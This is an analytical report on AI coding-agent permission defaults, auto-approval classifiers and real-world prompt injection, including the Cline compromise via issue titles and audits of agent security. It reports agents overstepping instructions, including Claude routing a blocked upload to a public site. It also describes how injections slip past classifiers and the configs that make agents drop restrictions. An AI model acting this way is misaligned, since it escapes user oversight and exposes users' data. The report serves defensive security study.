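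### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

To measure how well people review an agent's actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

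Anthropic compared the testers' answers with auto mode's verdicts on the same commands. Subtraction from its published totals gives the full breakdown.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so a typical tester would have added little even as a second reviewer.

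About 17% of testers refused the dangerous command when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because about five in six testers approved the command even when they had only just started. Either they weren't reading from the beginning or they didn't recognise the danger. Fatigue could explain the decline, but so could differences between testers, since each faced only one dangerous command. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers all along, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the command would appear.

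The testers probably did worse than developers would at work, because the project was artificial and they had nothing of their own at stake. A developer whose own database is at risk might read commands more carefully, although the 97% approval rate among real users gives little reason to expect this. Anthropic also commissioned the study and published it in the announcement that made its own product the default.

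The study doesn't report false alarms, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, so it doesn't block indiscriminately, but those tests used an earlier version of auto mode.

The comparison is also with average reviewers. Anthropic writes that for someone who approves every action carefully, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". The study didn't include a group of careful reviewers, so its results can't show how much worse auto mode would be for them.

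Requiring agents to ask permission may also make them less likely to exceed their instructions, even before anyone answers a prompt. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* reports on an academic study, *Overeager Coding Agents*, that ran four coding products about 7,500 times. OpenHands, which is built to ask permission, exceeded its instructions in 0.2–4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4–27.7% for Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Removing one sentence about getting the user's consent raised Claude Code's rate from 0% to 17.1%. The study measured how often agents exceed their instructions, not how well people answer prompts. The products also differ in other ways, and changing the model within one product changed the rate by up to 15.9 percentage points. But if agents overstep more often when they don't have to ask, an automatic check that replaces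 the prompts has more to catch than the prompts did.

### How auto mode decides

If a passage of incoming text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probes that screen text for auto mode add a warning to the agent's input but don't delete anything.

Ordinary code first approves the agent's safest actions, such as searching files or editing inside the project folder, where the user can review and undo changes. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a second model, the classifier. Auto mode also suspends the user's broadest rules, such as one that allows any command starting with Python, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

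The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but neither the agent's explanations nor the content that the agent has read. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address, and the agent obeys. The classifier receives the agent's request to send the passwords, but no user message that asks for this. Hostile text therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decision. Anthropic accepts that the classifier also can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job by its number, for example, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

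The default rules fall into four groups: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or disturbing other people's work. A user can authorise some of these actions, but only by naming them. For example, asking the agent to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise it to delete copies of the code on a shared server. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, including sending code or secrets to an outside party. To do that, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

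Even these "hard denies" are rules that a model applies. In its documentation, Anthropic tells users who want a hard guarantee to write a deny rule, which ordinary code enforces in every mode.

When auto mode blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode stopped it and asked the user what to do. An interactive session goes back to permission prompts after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. If the classifier returns no decision, the action doesn't run.

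Auto mode also checks work that one agent delegates to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed how untrusted text can pass for a user's request when agents call one another, and Anthropic describes the same risk. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the second agent starts, that agent's actions as it works, and its finished work before the first agent uses it.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick first stage allows or blocks each action, blocking it if uncertain. If the first stage flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the same information and may reverse the decision. Anthropic tested both arrangements before making auto mode the default.

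| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real ones) | Overeager actions missed (52 real ones) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is a dangerous step that the agent takes to help the user but that the user hasn't authorised. The slower stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. Anthropic accepted that trade-off, presumably because users would go back to bypassing all checks if one in twelve ordinary actions were blocked.

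The classifier missed nine of the 52 actions (17%). With so small a sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. The 52 actions arose in real work and looked like reasonable steps, so they are a harder test than a clearly dangerous command placed in a prompt, and probably closer to what users face.

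### The Apollo pilot and the flagged sessions

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier in a two-week pilot by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered data theft, other threats to safety and a broad range of failures. Anthropic strengthened the classifier using a set of successful attacks from Apollo, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

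On those unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the old version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new version would miss nearly 8% of them (0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88%). The improvement therefore didn't come only from memorising the attacks that Apollo had shared.

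Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in real use, because Apollo built the attacks to find failures. But the figure could understate the miss rate against a determined attacker. Anthropic doesn't say whether Apollo revised its attacks in response to the stronger classifier, and such adaptive attacks broke most of the published defences that Nasr and colleagues studied.

From May to June 2026, Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning damage on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database. Harm scoring 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

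These shares are hard to interpret because they are of flagged sessions, not all sessions. In an invented example, each mode has 10,000 sessions, six of which involve serious harm. If the safety systems flag 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic gives neither the number of sessions flagged nor the total in each mode. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the tester study, in which auto mode and people were given the same commands.

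### From option to default in seven months

The change took place in steps.

| Date in 2026 | Status of auto mode |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Optional research preview in Claude Code on the Team plan |
| 10 July | Available to all Claude Code users |
| 14 August | Default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans |
| Late October | Default for new sessions in most Claude applications on Pro, Max and Team |
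| By late November | Default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, including through other companies' cloud services |

When auto mode launched, administrators had to approve it before their staff could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) recommended using it in isolated environments. Hall's *PSA* (2026) confirmed the August change on the day it took effect. By then, Anthropic was switching the mode on for people working on their ordinary computers, but still advised them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

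According to Anthropic's documentation, sessions still start with manual approval for organisations that use the company's configuration for American health-privacy law, and for users who have set and kept a different default. The same page states that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

Anthropic has a commercial reason to want fewer approval prompts. Vorwerck (2026), writing for the company in *Running auto mode in production*, says that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Even the satisfied customers in her article go back to manual review for some work. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks each action himself when Claude works on live infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people.

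Anthropic draws a similar line in some of its products. Automatic approval is the default in the browser assistant's newer side panel, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, but Claude must still ask before entering sensitive information into a website and may not make purchases at all. Claude Duet, an assistant announced on 21 October, uses the same classifier as Claude Code but waits for the user's consent before sending a message, paying, signing or deleting, according to Inc. Russia. People may review these prompts more as they review plans, because there are few of them and each concerns something that matters, but nobody has yet published a test of this.

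### Defaults at OpenAI, Google and GitHub

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as it stood in May 2026, describes a default sandbox in which Codex can change files only in the current project and can't use the network. Codex works without asking for approval within those limits and asks when it needs to go beyond them. These requests go to the user by default, but the user can choose to send them to a separate agent, Auto-review, instead.

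Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. Without Auto-review, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, so a person had to step in only three times. In tests on synthetic cases, Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run hostile code or send data out. The injection figure falls to 90.2% when it includes destructive deletions and data tampering, though OpenAI's researchers thought many of the extra misses weren't serious.

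The two companies therefore used a model's judgement at different points. In Codex, ordinary code confines most actions and the reviewer decides only on exceptions. In Claude Code, the sandbox is a separate setting, and when it is off, the classifier is often the last barrier between a shell command and the rest of the computer.

Google's Antigravity has gone through several sets of controls. Agentpedia, an unofficial guide, lists three older settings for shell commands: ask every time, run freely inside a sandbox, or always proceed, which Google labels "high autonomy, high risk". An earlier Agentpedia guide described a default in which the agent decided which commands were safe to run without asking. The blogger DeepakNess quotes Google's documentation as saying that the sandbox was first released only on Apple computers and was off by default. A reply in the Google developer forum thread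 *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken* describes newer "Sandboxed" and "Full access" modes, with the sandboxed mode still requiring the user's approval before the agent touches anything outside trusted folders. None of these sources gives the default in late 2026. If Agentpedia's description of the early default is right, the agent was reviewing its own commands. That is weaker than either company's separate reviewer, because an injection that misleads the agent can also mislead its review.

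GitHub chose a more cautious approach for Copilot in October 2026. In the assisted mode that Thomas describes in *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement*, a model approves only actions that it classes as clearly safe and leaves the rest to a person. This should lead to more requests for approval than auto mode, where Claude usually looks for another route by itself, but a person still decides the doubtful cases.

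### A reviewer that doesn't tire but can be wrong

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study would still have gone through. On the study's figures, auto mode lets through about one eighth as many dangerous commands as the testers did. That advantage would disappear if users responded by running eight times as many equally risky actions. This is plausible, since an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro told Vorwerck that he usually runs three or four sessions at once.

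A tired developer may approve a command that a colleague would refuse, whereas an attack that gets past an automatic classifier can work against everyone who uses it. No attack succeeded against auto mode in the Trajectory Labs evaluation, but Rehberger later reported one that usually does.

Unlike a sandbox, a classifier has to judge whether an upload is reasonable, and it can be wrong. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI report that testers found cases in which the company's reviewer, Auto-review, could be misled into approving commands, and they don't expect such systems ever to give deterministic guarantees. Auto-review also never examines what happens inside the sandbox.

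A sandbox can't tell a wanted upload from a theft when both go to an approved site. A classifier can at least compare the upload with the user's request, so there is good reason to use both. For its own staff, OpenAI combines Auto-review with a compulsory sandbox and a network policy that requires approval for unfamiliar sites. Claude Code can also combine the two. When its sandbox is on, Claude has to list the sites that a command needs, and the classifier reviews the list along with the command. Ordinary code then allows that one command to reach only the listed sites. The classifier may still approve the wrong site.

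## Attacks in the wild, audits and surveys

Nearly all the attacks described so far were demonstrations by researchers. Evidence about real attackers is much more limited and comes from searches of the public web, figures from security companies and a few incidents described in detail. Other researchers have reviewed dozens of applications at once to find out how common vulnerable products are, but the 2023 and 2026 reviews measured different things.

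### Injected text on public web pages

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for injected instructions on the public web. Its researchers used Common Crawl, an archive of the English-speaking web that saves two to three billion pages a month. They first looked for known phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Most matches were harmless, because research papers and security blogs quote the same phrases. The researchers then used Google's Gemini model to assess the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it was out of place on its page, and people checked the results.

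Most of what remained was unrelated to theft. Some site owners had hidden pranks, such as instructions to change the assistant's tone. Others told assistants what to put in a summary, to recommend the owner's business over its rivals, or to stay away. One site tried to lure agents to a page that sends endless text, presumably to waste time and money. Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data, and one of its examples was plainly a site owner's experiment. Several sites contained commands to delete files on a user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work. It saw no significant use of the data-theft methods that researchers published in 2025.

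The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so the rise may be due to chance. It easily could be if cases rose from 25 to 33, but not if they rose from 2,500 to 3,300.

If OpenAI is right that the attacks most likely to succeed now resemble ordinary deceptive messages, a search for known phrases will also miss them. The archive leaves out most social media and contains no private email or shared documents, where several of the product attacks described earlier began. A site can also hide its instructions from the archive, as Ayush Paul's directory did by appearing only to Claude. In the earlier formula, *e* × *c* × *a*, Google measured only one part of *e*, the amount of hostile text present. It didn't measure how many agents read the text or obeyed it.

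An academic search the same month had similar results. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how common such text is and what the people who write it want. According to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), the search covered 1.2 billion web addresses and found about 15,300 injected texts, or roughly one for every 78,000 addresses. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments and metadata. Marketers, publishers and ordinary site owners wrote some of the texts.

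Advertising may be the most established use of injection so far. Check Point also cites a Microsoft study that found 50 cases, from 31 companies, of "Summarize with AI" links on company websites that contained a hidden instruction. One click left a lasting note in the assistant's memory to treat the company as a trusted source. The user then gets slanted advice and has no obvious way to notice. Limits on an agent's tools wouldn't prevent this, just as they wouldn't help a recruiter whose assistant obeys instructions in a CV, because the harm is in the assistant's answer.

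### Detection figures and criminal tools

Check Point Research reports that its detections of long malicious texts increased about fivefold between March and May 2026. They approached 1% of all the prompts it observed in May, which implies about 0.2% in March. Detections of short malicious texts stayed roughly level. Check Point sells protection against these attacks, so it benefits if customers think the attacks are spreading.

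Check Point takes the rise as a sign that indirect injection is becoming a practical threat, because web pages and documents are long while users' messages are usually short. But length is only a proxy for where a text came from. Check Point notes that prompts grew over the period as agents took in more outside content, and a longer prompt gives a detector more material to flag, including harmless material of the kind that filled Google's first search. A detection also shows at most that someone attempted an attack, not that anyone lost data. In the attacks that Check Point reviewed from late 2025, the most common aim was to extract the developer's standing instructions, which looks more like curiosity or preparation than theft.

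Criminals buy and sell AI tools, but mostly for purposes other than prompt injection. Check Point describes phishing kits with a built-in language model, voice agents that talk people into giving up one-time passcodes, and configuration files that make a coding agent drop its restrictions in every session. Buyers run these on their own AI tools and use them against other people. None of them takes over a victim's assistant, so an active criminal market in AI tools isn't evidence that prompt injection is common.

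ClawHavoc was a campaign against users of the personal agent program OpenClaw. Someone put 44 malicious add-ons in the program's online store, and users downloaded them more than 12,500 times. Each download installed software that steals passwords. The victims ran agents, but ordinary malicious software stole their passwords, so a model that resisted every injected instruction might not have protected them.

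Secrets also leak without an attacker. Check Point scanned about 46,500 published software packages and found that 428 accidentally included a file in which Claude Code stores the commands its user has approved. About one in 13 of those files contained working credentials. Dragos's November 2026 experiment, which used nearly two million traceable secrets, concerned another leak that defences against injection don't prevent.

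### The Cline compromise

The best-documented case of real exploitation involves Cline, the coding agent in which Rehberger had found an image leak in August 2025. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers set up an agent running on Claude to automatically read and respond to new GitHub issues, which are public bug reports and requests that anyone with an account can file. The agent could also run shell commands, according to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account (Rizwan, 2026).

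The handler pasted each issue's title straight into the agent's prompt, so a stranger could put instructions there. The agent had few permissions, but it shared a cache of reusable files with the job that published Cline's nightly test version. An attacker who controlled the agent could leave altered files in the cache and, once the nightly job used them, steal that job's publishing credentials. Those credentials also worked for Cline's ordinary releases.

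Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found the flaw in late December. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) reports that he tested the injection on his own copy of the project and the agent complied every time. The agent used Claude Opus 4.5, which had won Gray Swan's comparison a few weeks earlier, but that did little to protect Cline.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He tried again on 8 January, messaged Cline's chief executive on 18 January, and wrote once more on 7 February, when he received a ticket number. He published the flaw on 9 February, 39 days after his first report, and Cline removed the handler within 30 minutes.

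By then someone else had probably broken in. Khan noticed that several nightly release jobs had failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way that matched the traces of an attack tool he had written and published. On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told him they had working credentials for Cline, and he told Cline. It replied the next day that it had replaced all its publishing credentials and that users needed to do nothing. But it had deleted the wrong token for npm, the public library from which programmers install JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active.

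Early on 17 February someone used that token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line program. The only change was an added line that installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. The security company StepSecurity estimated that people downloaded the altered version roughly 4,000 times in that period (The Hacker News, 2026). A researcher at Endor Labs, another security company, considered the impact low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the added line didn't start its background service.

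Cline maintains that it delivered no malicious code and reports that nobody accessed users' data. But OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists the release as malicious, which seems fair for a package that secretly installs an agent.

The intruder likely got in by prompt injection, but this is not certain. Khan called the issue handler the most obvious way in but said he couldn't confirm it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* gives a fuller account, in which another bug hunter found Khan's test code before Khan had announced anything and used it on the real project. According to the AI Incident Database, Khan has said he never tested on Cline's own repository.

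Cline removed the handler, stopped its release jobs from using the shared cache, and replaced its long-lived npm token with a system that ties each release to a particular automated job. None of these repairs depended on a better model. Cline also promised a proper process for answering security reports, which might have prevented the episode. Other projects were slower to learn from it. The researchers who took over three companies' coding agents with a single hostile bug report did so in August, six months later.

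### Why there has been no disaster

In January 2026 Willison, following Rehberger's argument about the normalization of deviance, predicted that coding agents would suffer a disaster comparable to the loss of Challenger that year. It had not happened by November. The nearest case is Cline, whose users had to do little more than remove a program. Larger attacks have reached people who use coding agents. A campaign called Megalodon hit more than 5,500 code repositories in one afternoon and planted persistent code inside Claude Code and other tools. But Check Point classes it as a supply-chain attack, meaning it spread through software its victims already trusted. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) likewise found in June that confirmed incidents were concentrated in packages, connectors and marketplaces, and that injection attacks were still mostly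 confined to laboratories.

Better defences could explain some of this. The makers of the most widely used assistants, which are the most valuable targets, have done the most to block leaks and train their models to resist attacks. But throughout 2025 and 2026, researchers kept finding basic flaws in products built with less care. Defences wouldn't have stopped criminals who wanted to exploit those products.

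A lack of interest among attackers fits the evidence better. Google says that attackers weigh effort against reward, and that prompt injection used to be an exotic technique aimed at systems that often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably even once compromised. Attackers also had easier methods. One group described by Check Point collected logins for AI services from more than 30,000 configuration files that developers had left exposed online, without using prompt injection. Google expects interest in injection to grow as agents become more capable and attackers use agents to do their own work with less effort.

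Attacks may also go unnoticed. An agent normally acts under its user's identity, so the logs show the user sending a file even if an attacker caused it. ShadowLeak left even less evidence. If an attacker steals a password-reset message and the victim's bank account is emptied a month later, she is unlikely to suspect her email assistant. Many small thefts could be missed this way, but this is a weaker explanation for the absence of a disaster, since a worm or a wiped company database would be hard to overlook.

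Luck helped limit the damage at Cline. Until 9 February, whoever controlled the nightly job could have taken the credentials for Cline's editor extension, which had passed five million installations, many of which update automatically. The intruder who eventually published something chose the smaller command-line program instead and made a harmless addition to it.

Luck and attackers' lack of interest therefore seem to explain more of the quiet record than defences do, though nobody can measure how much each contributes. The record is weak evidence that applications are secure, because either factor could change without warning from laboratory tests. It isn't good evidence for Willison's view either, because a long run without accidents would be expected before a disaster if Rehberger is right, but also if he is wrong.

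### Two audits that can't be compared

In *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) first tried existing attacks on ten commercial applications and had partial success on only two. Some applications treated user input as material to analyse rather than a question to answer. Others required a fixed format, or took so many steps that the attack ran out of time.

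The team then built HouYi, a tool that infers what an application does from its replies, writes a text designed to separate the attacker's request from the developer's instructions, and revises the text after each failure. HouYi succeeded against 31 of 36 applications (86%), and ten vendors, including the note-taking software company Notion, confirmed the findings. The increase from two in ten to 31 in 36 is an early example of how much better attacks work when the attacker can revise them.

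In all of these tests, the attacker was the application's own user and the victim was its developer. The user tried to copy the developer's hidden instructions or use the underlying model for free. The researchers deliberately excluded poisoned web pages and emails, so the 86% doesn't measure the share of applications that would have leaked a user's data to a stranger.

The 2026 review, Neelou and colleagues' AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), rates 100 agents in ten classes, from coding tools to voice operators, without attacking them. According to the framework page from Adversa AI, the security company behind the project, an automated chain of AI systems gathers public documents and published research on each agent and turns them into scores. People review flagged results and approve the final list. The scores describe each agent's default settings, as far as the documents cover them.

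| | HouYi, 2023 | AIRQ, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36 applications built on language models | 100 agents |
| Method | Live attacks | Scoring of public documents |
| Attacker considered | The application's own user | Users and outside content |
| Main result | 31 applications (86%) gave way | 11% rated both capable and well defended |
| Other result | 10 vendors confirmed the findings | 98% have all three parts of the lethal trifecta |

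*Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (Help Net Security, 2026) takes its headline from the share of agents in AIRQ's top group. But AIRQ places another 33% above its threshold for defences. These agents miss the top group only because they have a smaller attack surface, which is not a security failing. In total, 44% of agents meet AIRQ's own standard for being well defended, and the remaining 56% fall short.

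Adversa AI announced that 98% of agents are "critically vulnerable out of the box". Under its published rules, an agent counts toward this figure if it has all three parts of the trifecta by default, however well its maker has guarded them, so even an agent protected by CaMeL would count. The figure is useful for showing how widespread the dangerous combination is, but it doesn't show that 98 agents have an exploitable flaw.

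The scores also depend on what is public. A published vulnerability raises an agent's exposure score, while a defence that the public can't verify earns only limited credit. A secretive company with good controls can therefore score badly on defence. Neelou and colleagues write that 83% of claimed defences have no public evidence to support them. They also warn that a clean record may mean only that nobody has looked for flaws, which is true of vulnerability reports too.

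The overall score needs even more care. With attack surface A and blast radius B each on a scale of 1 to 10, and defences D from 0 to 15, it is

B × (A × D/7 + 5) / (A + 5).

Adversa AI's formula can give an agent with adequate defences the same score as one with none. An agent with an attack surface (A) of 5, a modest blast radius of 4 and adequate defences of 7 scores 4 × (5 + 5)/10 = 4. An agent with the same attack surface, twice the blast radius and no defences scores 8 × (0 + 5)/10, which is also 4. Adversa AI designed the formula to reward capability, as a measure of how much risk a company can bear, so a buyer who reads the score as a safety grade will be misled.

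These two audits can't show whether security improved between 2023 and 2026, because the products, the attackers and the definition of failure all changed. Comparing the 86% of applications that were vulnerable in 2023 with the 98% in 2026 would give a 12-point decline in security, while using the 56% with inadequate defences as the 2026 figure would give a 30-point improvement. Measuring a trend would require live attacks on comparable products in both years, by attackers with similar skill and time.

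AIRQ also describes a fast-changing market at a single point in time. In June, Neelou and colleagues wrote that none of the 100 agents had an injection detector on by default. In August, Anthropic made auto mode, which includes such a detector, the default in Claude Code on most plans.

### What the professionals think

OWASP ranked prompt injection first in its 2023 list of risks for language-model applications, as Liu and colleagues noted at the time, and again in its 2025 list. Its separate list for agents starts with goal hijacking, which injection can cause. Security professionals have thus regarded injection as the leading problem for three years. But these rankings are relative, so injection could stay first even if attacks became ten times harder, as long as no other risk overtook it.

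In April 2026 CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies issued guidance on AI agents. This is some evidence of informed concern, since officials presumably wouldn't have issued it if they thought vendors had the problem under control. The guidance contains no data on how often attacks succeed, and its publication doesn't show that anyone has followed it.
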